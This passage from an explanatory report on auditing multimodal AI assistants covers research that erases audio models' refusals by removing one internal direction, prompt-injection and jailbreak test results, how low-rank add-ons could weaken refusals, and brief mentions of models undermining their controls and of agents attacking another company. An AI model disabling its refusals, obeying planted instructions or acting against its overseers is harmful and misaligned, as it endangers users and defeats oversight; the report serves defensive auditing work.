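Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used a narrower intervention to study why models refuse harmful speech. They turned 588 harmful requests and 588 harmless ones on related subjects into synthetic speech. At each point they tested in a model, they took the difference between the average internal values for harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction r. They then removed that direction from the values x:

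x′ = x − (x · r) r

For example, with r = (1, 0), this turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). They then rescale the result to the original vector's length, giving (0, 5), so that a general weakening of the signal can't explain the effect.

The refusal margin, G, measures the outcome by comparing the model's scores for first words that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", with its scores for those that usually begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A higher G means a stronger tendency to refuse. The table shows how G changed in Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 language-model layers, on four kinds of harm that the researchers left out when calculating the directions.

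| Where they removed the direction | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Connector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Connector, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Language model, layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Language model, layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Language model, layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Language model, layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Language model, layer 20 | −5.43 |

The average margin was 6.85 before the intervention at layer 16, so removing one direction there erased the margin. The other four models also depended most on middle-to-late layers of the language model, and the interfaces tested had far smaller effects. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing a direction calculated from typed requests alone had 99% of the effect of removing the audio direction during spoken requests. The model thus seems to refuse spoken requests largely through mechanisms inherited from its text-only language model.

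A classifier on internal values can mislead an auditor, because information can be present at one point in the model without the answer depending on that point alone. At layer 8, the values separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction hardly changed the margin.

Foo and Lee state that they have not shown where the model computes refusal. They measured how much the margin falls when they remove one direction, and later layers may compensate for damage to an earlier one. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, though layer 15 has a large effect on its own. The size of the effect also depends on the harmless requests, which followed fixed templates, unlike the harmful ones. With more natural harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, still far larger than at layer 8.

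The near-zero result at the connector supports only a limited conclusion. When the researchers replaced the audio encoder's entire output with zeros, the margin fell by 4.7 on 16 recordings, so the refusals depended on the sound. They tested at most 16 directions at the connector, and a more complicated pattern there could still affect refusals. They also studied untampered models, so the result doesn't show that a connector from an unknown supplier is safe.

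A change in the margin doesn't always change the written answer. Removing a direction in the language model lowered the margin by 5.6 to 7.7 in four of the models, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, 49% of Voxtral's, 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA's. Anyone who traces a failure in the office assistant this way should therefore confirm the result on complete answers. They should also confirm it with recordings of real employees, because every voice in the study was synthetic.

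## What developers have tested and published

Tracing a failure to one part of a model requires the model's weights, which buyers of a commercial assistant don't normally have. They depend on what the developer publishes, mainly in system cards and model cards, which describe a model and the tests its developer ran. In recent cards, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report some tests of individual parts, but these mostly test the model separately from the safeguards around it. Published safety results for an encoder or connector alone are much harder to find.

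### With and without safeguards

OpenAI ran the content-safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour was acceptable. It did the same when testing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI points out that this measures only one layer of protection, because the product also has classifiers. Because the tests left out OpenAI's safeguards, a developer who builds the office assistant on Astra with different filters could still use the results.

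Anthropic made a similar comparison in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. Safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, the company's own product, helped the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. A company that builds on the API has to supply such instructions itself.

Safeguards can account for much of a good test result. The Decoder reports that prompt injections against Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, but only with a product setting called Auto Mode switched on. Prompt injections are instructions that a stranger plants in material the model reads, like the sentence printed on the invoice. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3% for similar scenarios, but this bound doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

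OpenAI and Anthropic also publish results from Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports Gray Swan results for two Google models.

| Model | Test of planted instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own automated attacks | 99.79% resisted, up from 96.23% |
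| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% succeeded, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.7% succeeded |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's benchmark | None succeeded |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies because the tests used different attacks and measured success differently. OpenAI's figure is an average over single queries, while the Opus 5 figure counts attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21% per query would rise to 3.1% over 15 queries.

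The totals also don't show whether a model ignored an instruction planted in a picture or simply couldn't read it.

### Results for each kind of input

GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images and returns only text, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*. The vision section of the system card reports how often the model responded safely to prohibited requests that combine text and images. Astra generally improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI describes a decline on hateful content as not statistically significant. That description is hard to interpret without the number of cases, because with 100 cases even a fall from 97 safe answers to 93 would not be significant.

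A newer model can score better on one category of harm and worse on another. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, an aggregator's table, lists scores for older OpenAI models on what appears to be the same family of tests. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on hate and 94.6% on illicit content, while GPT-5's reasoning version scored 96.8% and 98.8%. Anyone who relies on these figures should check them against OpenAI's own system cards, but the differences show why a single average for image safety isn't enough.

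Google publishes changes between versions instead of scores for each version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) compares the model with Gemini 3.6 Flash on automated tests. Violations on text requests rose by 1.17 percentage points, violations on requests with images didn't change, and unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 points. Google's reviewers found that the flagged cases were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

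A reader can't judge these changes without the starting score. A rise of 1.17 points could take the violation rate from 0.5% to 1.67%, more than tripling it, or from 20% to 21.17%. The reader also can't add up changes across several cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that image violations fell by 2.3% compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google has since changed its evaluations and warns that results from different cards aren't directly comparable.

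Gemini 3.7 Flash also accepts audio and video, but its table has no safety result for either. Both inputs matter for office work, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertises a newer model for tasks that combine them with spreadsheets, PDFs and charts.

*Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), Google DeepMind's card for a model that listens and answers in speech, reports three audio benchmarks, all of which measure skill. Outside companies ran two of them. Scale AI tested long spoken conversations, and Artificial Analysis tested reasoning about recordings. The card mentions automated safety tests, human evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) but gives no results from them.

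On the reasoning benchmark, the model scored 95.9% at its highest thinking setting and 70.5% at its lowest. A setting that can change ability that much may also change refusals, so reports of safety scores should include the setting.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* is similarly uneven. Google tested every size without safety filters and found "minimal policy violations" for text and image inputs. The report gives no figures for this finding, and its safety results don't mention audio, which three of the five sizes accept. It does include detailed transcription scores and some measurements of single encoders, such as the small image encoder's memory use, which quantization cut from 400 to 200 megabytes. It doesn't report any safety tests of single encoders.

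The report gives the exact resizing procedure (bicubic), which most cards leave out. A tester can use it to reproduce the picture the encoder receives and check whether hidden text appears.

The table compares the documents on the points that matter for testing a product part by part. "Separate results" means results for anything smaller than the finished product.

| Model | Inputs covered | Separate results | Outside testers | Safety numbers | Comparison after a change |
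|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Text, images | Model without safeguards; vision tests cover the whole model | Gray Swan | Safe-response rates, including a table for images | Same image tests on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Opus 5 | Text; computer use | With and without the product's system prompt | Gray Swan | Attack success rates | Opus 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Text, images, audio, video | None for encoder or connector | None named for safety; Google's red team is separate from the model team | Changes only, for text and images | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
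| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Text, images, audio, video | None for encoder or connector | Scale AI and Artificial Analysis, for audio skills only | None | Relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro's frontier assessment |
| Gemma 4 | Text, images; audio in three sizes | Encoder memory and speed | None named for safety | None | Gemma 3 and 3n, without figures |

The comparisons in the last column don't isolate the effect of adding a new kind of input, because successive versions differ in many other ways. A developer who wants to know whether adding speech weakened refusals of typed requests would need the saved checkpoints and repeated tests described earlier.

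### When a developer adds a modality

OpenAI has sometimes issued a new document for a new kind of output. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) described one network trained on text, images and audio together. In March 2025, when users could generate images with the same model, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). OpenAI writes that the feature can produce photorealistic pictures and transform ones that users supply, and that it benefits from existing safety infrastructure and lessons from the company's earlier image and video generators, DALL·E and Sora.

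Google often publishes a separate model card for each product. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, updated on 2 September 2026, and another for the Gemini 3.8 audio models, updated on 24 September. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* covers a model that takes text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. Buyers therefore need the card for the exact model they use, and may have to follow its references to older cards for details of the training data or test methods.

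A developer may publish a new model card without repeating every test. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro for severe risks, such as help with weapons, because the voice model was less capable. This is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, since a weaker model is unlikely to know more, but it doesn't show whether the voice model refuses spoken requests as reliably as typed ones. Refusals depend on the form of the request, as Shayegani and colleagues found when they asked models for a location instead of a written answer.

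Longer documents don't necessarily solve the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such documents, writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for that model. He complains that he often couldn't tell what a score meant, and that Google switched between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the baseline, choosing whichever made Argon look better. This is one reader's judgement, but testers can guard against selective comparisons by using the same baseline throughout.

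### What a missing result means

A test result can be missing for several reasons. GPT-6 Astra has no audio input, so the lack of an audio test isn't a gap. Google says it ran safety evaluations of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, so it has results that the model card doesn't include. For severe risks, Google discloses that it relied on another model's assessment.

Outsiders don't know whether developers have tested encoders and connectors separately. The cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and the Gemma 4 report contain no safety or robustness score for either part alone. Astra's vision section gives results only for the whole model. Google and OpenAI may have run such tests and kept the results private, because an attacker could use a list of an encoder's weaknesses. Mowshowitz attributes Google's vague account of its safeguards to trade secrecy.

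Meta's safety testing is less clear. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes how Meta added vision to Llama, but this is a competitor's account of the design and gives no evidence of what safety tests Meta ran or published.

A buyer should record a missing encoder result as "unknown" rather than "untested" or "passed". The buyer can ask the developer whether anyone attacked the encoder directly, what perturbation budget they used, and whether the product still uses the version they tested.

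### Why developers test the whole system

Developers have good reason to concentrate on end-to-end tests, because users receive answers from the complete product, including its filters and system prompt. In its card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes making its evaluations "more product-grounded" and moving away from simply matching content against a list of prohibited categories. Google likewise writes in the Gemma 4 report that safe applications need a system-level approach, with safeguards suited to each use.

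Scores for single parts can also be poor predictors of how a whole model responds to an attack. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 share an image encoder but responded very differently to the same attack. A model like GPT-4o, where one network processes every input and output, may have no separate encoder file to test.

But an end-to-end score applies only to the combination tested. If the office assistant's developers replace the image encoder, the old score no longer covers the product and doesn't help them decide which tests to repeat. Separate results for each part would be especially useful for open-weight models such as Gemma 4, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain or replace a part and leave out the filters. The developer of a closed product controls every change and can rerun the full test after each one.

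### Keeping the language model frozen

Some developers limit retesting by leaving the language model's weights unchanged when they add vision or speech. According to Microsoft's report, Meta did this in its Llama vision models by adding Flamingo-style cross-attention layers. Microsoft says this design scores lower on visual benchmarks than full fine-tuning, but that full fine-tuning often weakens a model's original language skills.

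Microsoft's alternative, Phi-4-Multimodal, has a frozen language model of 3.8 billion parameters and a separate set of LoRA weights for each new modality. The set for pictures has 370 million parameters and the one for speech 460 million. Each modality also has its own encoder and connector. In a layer with a LoRA add-on, the calculation is

h = Wx + s · BAx

Here x is the layer's input, W the frozen weights, and A and B the added ones. The switch s is 1 when the add-on is active and 0 otherwise. The speech add-on has rank 320, so A reduces its input to 320 numbers before B expands them again. For a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix, this adds about 2 million trainable weights to 9.4 million frozen ones.

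When the input is only text, s is 0 and every layer calculates exactly what it did before. If the tokenizer, system prompt, numerical precision and serving software also stay the same, the model assigns the same probability to each possible next word, so earlier text-only tests remain valid. The developer can easily check this by sending the same typed requests to both versions and comparing the probabilities. Any difference beyond rounding error means something else has changed. The same guarantee applies to the Llama design if the model skips the new cross-attention layers when there is no picture.

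The guarantee ends as soon as an add-on is active. Foo and Lee erased a model's tendency to refuse by removing one direction r from its internal values. A rank-one add-on can remove such a direction from the output of a weight matrix W, with B = −r and A = rᵀW (for r of length 1). Phi's speech add-on has rank 320. Frozen weights therefore can't prevent an add-on from weakening refusals. This doesn't show that Microsoft's training weakened them, and its picture training included safety examples.

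An outsider can also choose whether the add-on is active. If someone attaches a blank picture to a typed request, the model processes the request with different weights from the ones that passed the text tests. Users can also cause this by accident. If an employee uploads a receipt and then types an unrelated question, the add-on will probably stay active because the picture is still part of the conversation.

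Combinations still need testing when the add-ons are separate. Microsoft trained vision first, then speech, then both together. In the joint stage, it kept the language model, audio encoder and audio connector frozen but retrained the image encoder, image connector and image add-on.

| Input | Parts used besides the language model | Effect of the joint stage |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | None | None; earlier text tests stay valid |
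| Speech | Audio encoder, audio connector, speech add-on | None of these is among the parts Microsoft retrained |
| Picture and typed question | Image encoder, image connector, picture add-on | All three changed; repeat the image tests |
| Picture and spoken question | Both encoders, both connectors, picture add-on | New combination; needs its own tests |

According to Microsoft's description of the design, a spoken question about a picture goes through the picture add-on, so refusals that the speech add-on learned may not apply. The spoken questions in the joint training data were synthetic. Microsoft discarded recordings that its speech recogniser transcribed badly, so the model was trained mainly on clear voices.

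When a model card describes a model as "frozen", testers need to check which parts were frozen and during which stages of training. Phi's language model is frozen, so earlier text tests still apply, but its image encoder kept changing until the end of training. Gemma 4's encoders were frozen during pre-training while its language model learned. Earlier tests of an encoder can still apply if later training also leaves it unchanged, but the model's refusals of typed requests need retesting.

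### Filters for pictures and speech

A filter is the one part that developers can easily test alone, because it only has to decide whether a file or an answer breaks a rule. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT Images 2.0 checks all text and pictures that go into the image generator, and then the finished picture before the user sees it. According to Mowshowitz, Google's safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon include classifiers, fixed search patterns, probes of the model's internal activations and monitors of its written reasoning.

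Google also offers ShieldGemma 2, an open image filter that developers can place in front of their own models. According to the *ShieldGemma model card*, Google tested it on outside datasets and on an internal set of synthetic pictures with about 500 examples for each harm policy. If half of those were harmful and the filter missed 10% of them, the margin of error on the miss rate would be about 3.7 percentage points. The larger uncertainty for an office is that the synthetic pictures may not resemble its own photographs and screenshots.

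Misses and false alarms need separate figures because harmful uploads are rare. Suppose 10 of an office's 10,000 monthly uploads are harmful, and the filter misses 10% of harmful files and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. It would block 9 harmful files and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the blocked files would be harmful. Employees might then ask the developer to loosen the filter, which would increase the misses. Google's figure for unjustified refusals can't be used to estimate these false alarms, because it covers the model's response to borderline prompts and isn't broken down by type of input.

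Published figures for speech filters are even scarcer. The Gemini 3.1 Flash Live card doesn't give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for spoken requests. One common design transcribes the speech and passes the transcript to a text filter, so either step can introduce errors. If transcription loses the harmful wording in 5% of harmful recordings and the text filter misses 10% of the rest, the total miss rate is 14.5%. A test with perfect transcripts would show only 10%. Transcription also discards tone and background sounds, which can change what a request means.

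Developers should check that the filter and the model fail independently before multiplying their failure rates. If the model answers 5% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10%, multiplication gives a combined failure rate of 0.5%. But if the two share an image encoder, one altered picture may mislead both, and the true rate on such pictures could approach 5%. The tester should run the same altered files through the filter alone, the model alone and the two together.

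Even an accurate content filter detects only the categories it was built for. A filter for violent, sexual or hateful content should let through an invoice with a printed instruction to report a different total, because the invoice contains none of these.

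## Auditing a stack and keeping the audit valid after changes

Developers publish little about their encoders and connectors, so a company that wants evidence about each part of its office assistant has to collect it itself or hire an auditor. Either way, the work starts with a record of the parts. A test result applies only to the files tested, and without a record nobody can tell later whether the assistant still runs on those files.

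### The record for each part

The table shows an imaginary record for an office assistant that accepts pictures and speech.

| Part | Supplier, version and hash | Training data | Frozen or trained | Tests on this file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | Open-source project; version and hash of the copy the server loads | None | Not applicable | Fuzzing, isolation, comparison with an ordinary viewer |
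| Image encoder | OpenAI, CLIP ViT-L/14; publisher's hash | 400 million captioned pictures, unpublished | Frozen | Direct attacks from 1/255 to 16/255 |
| Image connector | In-house, for this encoder and language model; own hash | 600,000 captioned pictures, each with a checksum | Trained from random weights | Attacks before and after the connector |
| Speech encoder | OpenAI, Whisper; publisher's hash | 680,000 hours of recordings, unpublished | Frozen | Files and a loudspeaker in a real room |
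| Speech connector | In-house, for this encoder and language model; own hash | Recordings with transcripts, each with a checksum | Trained from random weights | Attacks before and after the connector |
| Language model | Open-weight model, tuned in-house; own hash | Supplier's text, unpublished; own examples, listed | Trained | Refusals of typed, printed and spoken requests |

The connector rows name both an encoder and a language model because, as Wang and colleagues explain, training ties a connector to one such pair. The hash matters more than the name because if the developer quantizes the language model to save memory, the file changes and its refusals may change too, but the name may stay the same. The record should also include settings that aren't in any weights file, such as the resizing method, the system prompt, the filter thresholds and the number of visual tokens the server keeps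 under heavy load.

The training data for several widely used encoders is not public. OpenAI never released the pictures used to train CLIP or the recordings used to train Whisper, its speech recogniser, and Google trained SigLIP on an internal collection called WebLI. An auditor of a product built on these encoders can't search the training data for poisoned examples or check whether it included the test pictures. Complete models have the same problem. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores how much the company discloses, found that OpenAI did not clearly state its exact methods of acquiring data. Some open encoders come with a public list of training pictures, but these lists often contain web addresses, and the picture at an address can change later.

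### Bills of materials and signed weights

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, with their suppliers, versions and dependencies. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models. In CycloneDX, a model's entry can include its architecture, training datasets, performance figures and known limitations, and a pedigree field can identify the model it descends from. SPDX has separate profiles for models and datasets and can link a model to its training and testing data. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published draft guidance that would add a hash for each component to a bill's minimum contents. An auditor could then use the hash to identify a weights file without relying on its name.

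Both formats make most of the training description optional and rely on the supplier to fill it in, so a bill of materials records the supplier's claims. It can also contain accidental errors, such as an inventory that omits the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV. Developers will usually have to add their own field for which parts were frozen at which training stage, although this information largely determines which test results are still valid after a change.

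Developers can use signatures to check that nobody has altered the weights files. The supplier computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. A developer uses the matching public key to confirm who signed the list, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. The server should repeat this check whenever it loads the weights, because someone could replace a file after installation.

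A valid signature proves who signed a file and that it has not changed since, but not that the file is safe. A dishonest supplier can sign a poisoned connector, and the signature check will still pass. Signing does stop a stranger from swapping the file on a download site undetected, and it makes it hard for the supplier to deny later that they released it.

### Access and what it allows

How much of the record an auditor can verify depends on access.

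| Access | Possible tests | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | End-to-end tests; attacks borrowed from other models; repeated checks for changes in behaviour | Which part failed; whether a better-informed attacker would succeed |
| Weights | Direct attacks on each part; replacing parts; removing directions inside the language model; comparing hashes | What each training stage changed; where a suspicious behaviour came from |
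| Weights with training records and saved checkpoints | Comparing versions stage by stage; retraining without one task family; tracing suspect examples; confirming which parts stayed frozen | Triggers nobody has thought to search for; attacks nobody has invented |

Foo and Lee recommend that safety audits of speech models intervene on internal values rather than only read them with classifiers, and that auditors examine the inherited language model as well as the audio interface. Both require access to more than the model's answers. If a supplier offers only a query interface, the auditor can still do useful work, but the report should state the limited access next to the result.

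### What the embedded-evaluator pledges have produced

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These pledges are voluntary, unlike the audits that some laws require. By late November, the pledges had led mainly to access agreements.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions.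 Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers get a narrow task and need approval to publish.

Even METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The architecture exclusion could cover which encoder a model uses and how the connector works, so even an evaluator working in the company's offices might be unable to fill in the record above. This may not hinder METR's own work much, because its task is to assess risks from the whole model.

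On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for work that does not centre on image or audio components. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.

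ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. An auditor of a multimodal stack would want the same materials. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the program has narrow scopes, restricts contact with employees and gives no access to internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standard yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

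Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under such terms, an auditor couldn't publish an engineer's remark that an encoder stayed frozen without attestation or independent evidence. With checkpoints from before and after training, the auditor could establish this independently by comparing the encoder's weights.

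Two METR reviews show that giving evaluators more access can produce a better-informed judgement while leaving the public with less evidence to check it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied on a single internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive internal data. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

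Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writes that work on that assessment began well before the September pledge and is separate from it. He accepts that the redactions make the assessment harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would help others speed up.

### An assurance case for the office assistant

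After collecting evidence, an auditor still has to argue that it is enough. An assurance case is that argument in writing. It contains a claim about a system in a stated use, the evidence for the claim, and the assumptions it depends on. Engineers have long written assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants. AI developers usually call theirs safety cases.

For the office assistant, the claim could be that a stranger who emails the company an invoice can't use release 12 to get a wrong amount paid.

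| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A malformed file can't take over the payment server | Inventory of loaded decoders; fuzzing; isolation test | The live server loads the same libraries |
| Altered pictures rarely change the reported total | Direct attacks on the encoder, using real invoices | Attackers have no much stronger method |
| The connector contains no planted behaviour | In-house training from random weights; checksums of the data | Nobody poisoned the examples |
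| The language model doesn't obey instructions inside documents | Tests with typed documents | The documents resemble what strangers send |
| No payment leaves without an employee's approval | Code review; attempts to bypass the approval screen | Employees compare the amount with the invoice |
| **From parts to whole: these protections are enough together** | Skilled testers try to get a wrong amount paid, with full access and fixed time; a trial with real staff | The testers are as capable as likely attackers; release 12 is what they tested |

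The last row needs separate evidence because the whole system can be unsafe even when every part passes its own test. Suppose altered invoices change the reported total 5% of the time and employees overlook 20% of the wrong totals. The company would then pay the wrong amount on 1% of altered invoices, even though employees approved every payment. Measuring that 20% requires watching people use the assembled assistant. Employees who have approved hundreds of correct totals may stop comparing them with the invoices, so a short trial could underestimate how often they overlook errors.

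In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes evaluating at each stage of development whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. It adds that the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, showed why it shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (confining a model to a restricted environment).

End-to-end tests also have limits. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), an NPR article carried by the radio station WUSF, Alex Mallen of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. In the same article, Anka Reuel of Stanford warns that evaluating a whole system instead of just a model adds sources of variance. Testers should therefore repeat the same end-to-end trials several times and report how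 much the results differ before attributing a small change in results to a new release.

### Which results lapse after a change

A developer can make an audit out of date by changing the product before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. The institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, so its finding covers only the earlier version.

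Conclusions about all of a company's models also apply only as of a certain date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. METR published the review on 5 November, but the conclusion doesn't cover models finished between those dates.

For the office assistant, the record shows which files a new release changes. The table then shows what to repeat.

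| Change | Results that lapse | Why | Results that can stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder updated | Fuzzing and isolation of that decoder; comparison with an ordinary viewer | New code may have new flaws, or may rotate or resize pictures differently | Encoder, connector and answer tests, if the logged inputs for a fixed set of files are identical |
| Encoder replaced | Encoder attacks; attacks before and after the connector; end-to-end results involving that kind of input | The connector receives features it didn't learn from | Decoder fuzzing; typed-request tests, if the language model is unchanged |
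| Connector retrained | Backdoor checks; attacks before and after the connector; end-to-end results for inputs that pass through it | The language model receives different vectors and may behave differently, as GLM-5.2 did | Encoder tests; typed-request tests, if the language model stayed frozen |
| Modality added | Memory and time limits under load; filter coverage; typed refusals, if training changed the language model | New parts and new input combinations, none of which earlier tests covered | Tests of the old encoders and connectors alone, if unchanged |
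| Task family added | Refusals and false refusals in every form of input and output; effects of altered pictures on answers | Training on new tasks usually changes the language model | Decoder tests; attack results measured at a frozen encoder's output |

Old refusal results for speech can't be assumed to hold just because the base model is unchanged. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 both build on the same 7-billion-parameter language model, but they use different connectors and different versions of the speech encoder. In Foo and Lee's tests, Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the harmful spoken requests and Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68%. The two developers also trained their models differently, so the results don't show which difference caused the gap.

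The tester should check the conditions in the last column. Hashes show whether a file changed, logged inputs show whether the encoder receives the same pixels, and typed requests show whether the language model still gives the same probabilities. If one release contains several changes, the tester should combine their rows and also test the changes together.

A company that rents its model through an API may not know when the supplier changes something, but it can send a fixed set of requests every week and compare the answers. A clear shift is a reason to retest, but stable answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since a change may affect only requests outside the set.

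### Replacing the image encoder: a full example

Suppose the developer wants more protection against altered invoices and replaces the assistant's CLIP encoder with the FARE version trained at 4/255. FARE encoders work with the original connector, so the developer keeps it.

The developer first compares the two releases file by file. Only the encoder's hash should differ. If the new encoder expects a different image size, the resizing step has changed too, and the tests for text that appears only after an image is shrunk are also no longer valid. The new record entry lists CLIP as the model the new encoder was derived from, so CLIP's undisclosed training images remain part of the encoder's history even though the FARE training used a public dataset.

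If only the image encoder changes, the fuzzing results for the decoder remain valid. So do the results for typed and spoken requests, which never reach the image encoder. Text, pictures and speech give seven possible input combinations, four of which include a picture. With one test for each input combination on each of six tasks, the auditor repeats 24 tests and keeps the results of the other 18.

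The tester then attacks the new encoder with newly made patterns, because the old ones were made on ordinary CLIP and would make the new encoder look more robust than it is. The tester must also repeat the attacks before and after the connector, even though the connector file is the same, because the earlier tests measured how it responded to the old encoder's features. If the picture filter shares the encoder, it needs new tests for misses and false alarms.

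At 300 trials per cell, the end-to-end tests take 7,200 trials instead of 12,600. If each trial takes a minute to review, that is 120 hours of review instead of 210. Testing in two rounds, with 30 trials in every affected cell and then 300 new trials in the eight most worrying cells, reduces this to 3,120 trials and 52 hours.

The results may well be a reason not to upgrade. Schlarmann and colleagues found that this encoder protected LLaVA-1.5-7B better but made it noticeably worse at reading text in clean pictures. If the model misread the totals on 4% of ordinary invoices instead of 2%, a company that handles 5,000 invoices a month would get 100 more wrong totals each month, while it might receive only a few altered invoices a year.

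The second row of the assurance case would then have better evidence, but the whole claim might be weaker. The trial with staff is also no longer valid, because employees who see twice as many errors may check more carefully or may get tired of checking, and the old trial can't show which.

### When there is too much to retest

Developers can reasonably object that this is too much work to repeat after every update. With two releases a month, running all 42 cells at 300 trials each would mean 302,400 trials a year, or about 5,000 hours of review. That is roughly full-time work for three people, not counting tests of the harmless counterparts or attacks on the encoders. An AI judge would reduce the hours, but people would still have to check its judgments. A team with that workload might also delay security updates, which would leave the assistant less safe.

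The developer should rank the tests by exposure (who can reach a path and how much control they have over the file) and by consequence (how much harm one failure could do). An emailed invoice that can lead to a payment ranks high on both, so the developer repeats the tests for that path in every release that could affect their results. Tests for an employee's own voice note, which the assistant only summarises for that employee, can wait. The developer can release an urgent decoder patch after a short test of the most exposed paths, then run the remaining tests within days.

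Ranking paths works less well against attackers, who can choose a path because nobody tests it. A file format may receive only three files a month, all from someone looking for a weakness. The developer should therefore judge a path's exposure by whether an outsider can use it at all, and switch off paths that nobody needs.

Small changes can also add up. Ten updates may each shift the refusal rate by half a percentage point, which is too little to notice when each release is compared only with the one before it. Comparing each release with the last fully tested one makes the total shift visible.

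Some cells will still go untested for a long time. Suppose 12 of the 42 cells rank high enough to test in every release, and the developer picks five of the other 30 at random each time. After six releases, each low-ranked cell has about a one-in-three chance of never having been tested. Testing the 30 in a fixed rotation takes the same effort and covers all of them in six releases. Even then, a fault could go undetected for up to six releases, about three months at this pace, and a cell whose consequences nobody foresaw will be ranked wrongly throughout. The assurance case should list each cell's last test date and the release tested, so that whoever approves the assistant can see which results are out of date.

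## Who is responsible for which part under current rules

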